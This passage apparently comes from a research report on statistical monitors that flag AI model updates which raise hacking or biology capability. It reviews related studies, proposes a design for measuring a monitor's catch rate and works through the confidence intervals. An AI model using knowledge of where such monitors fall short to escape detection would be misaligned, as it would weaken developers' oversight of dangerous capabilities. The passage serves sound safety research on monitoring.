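Four studies come closest to measuring a catch rate. Chauvin and colleagues compared token probabilities with small changes to the weights, and Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared entropy with the quality of answers. Kim and colleagues compared routing drift with unsafe answers, and Nghiem and colleagues compared activation drift with misaligned ones. None of them tested its statistic against measured gains in hacking or biology, so their detection rates can't be used for d when the worry is a dangerous capability.

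A suitable study would need many versions of a model with known scores on hacking or biology tasks. Some updates would have to raise those scores sharply, and others would have to change the model just as much without raising them. The researchers would record the same statistics for every version, set the alarm threshold using only the harmless updates, and count how many of the dangerous updates exceeded it.

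Some of the material for testing this already exists. Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so a researcher could run Oak on hacking tasks with both kinds of indentation and check whether entropy, token counts or activation distances differ. Reformatting an ordinary model's prompts would provide a harmless comparison. AISI's experiment with larger token budgets is another case where hacking ability rises by a known amount while the weights stay the same. A developer could also compare the logged statistics of its training checkpoints with their evaluation scores.

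A handful of dangerous updates wouldn't be enough to estimate a monitor's catch rate precisely. If it caught three out of five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. In the example with a 5% prior risk, the risk remaining when the monitor raised no alarm could be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.5%. Catching 18 out of 30 would narrow the interval to roughly 41% to 77%, but few developers release that many models with a large jump in dangerous capability, so developers would probably have to pool their results or rely on checkpoints.
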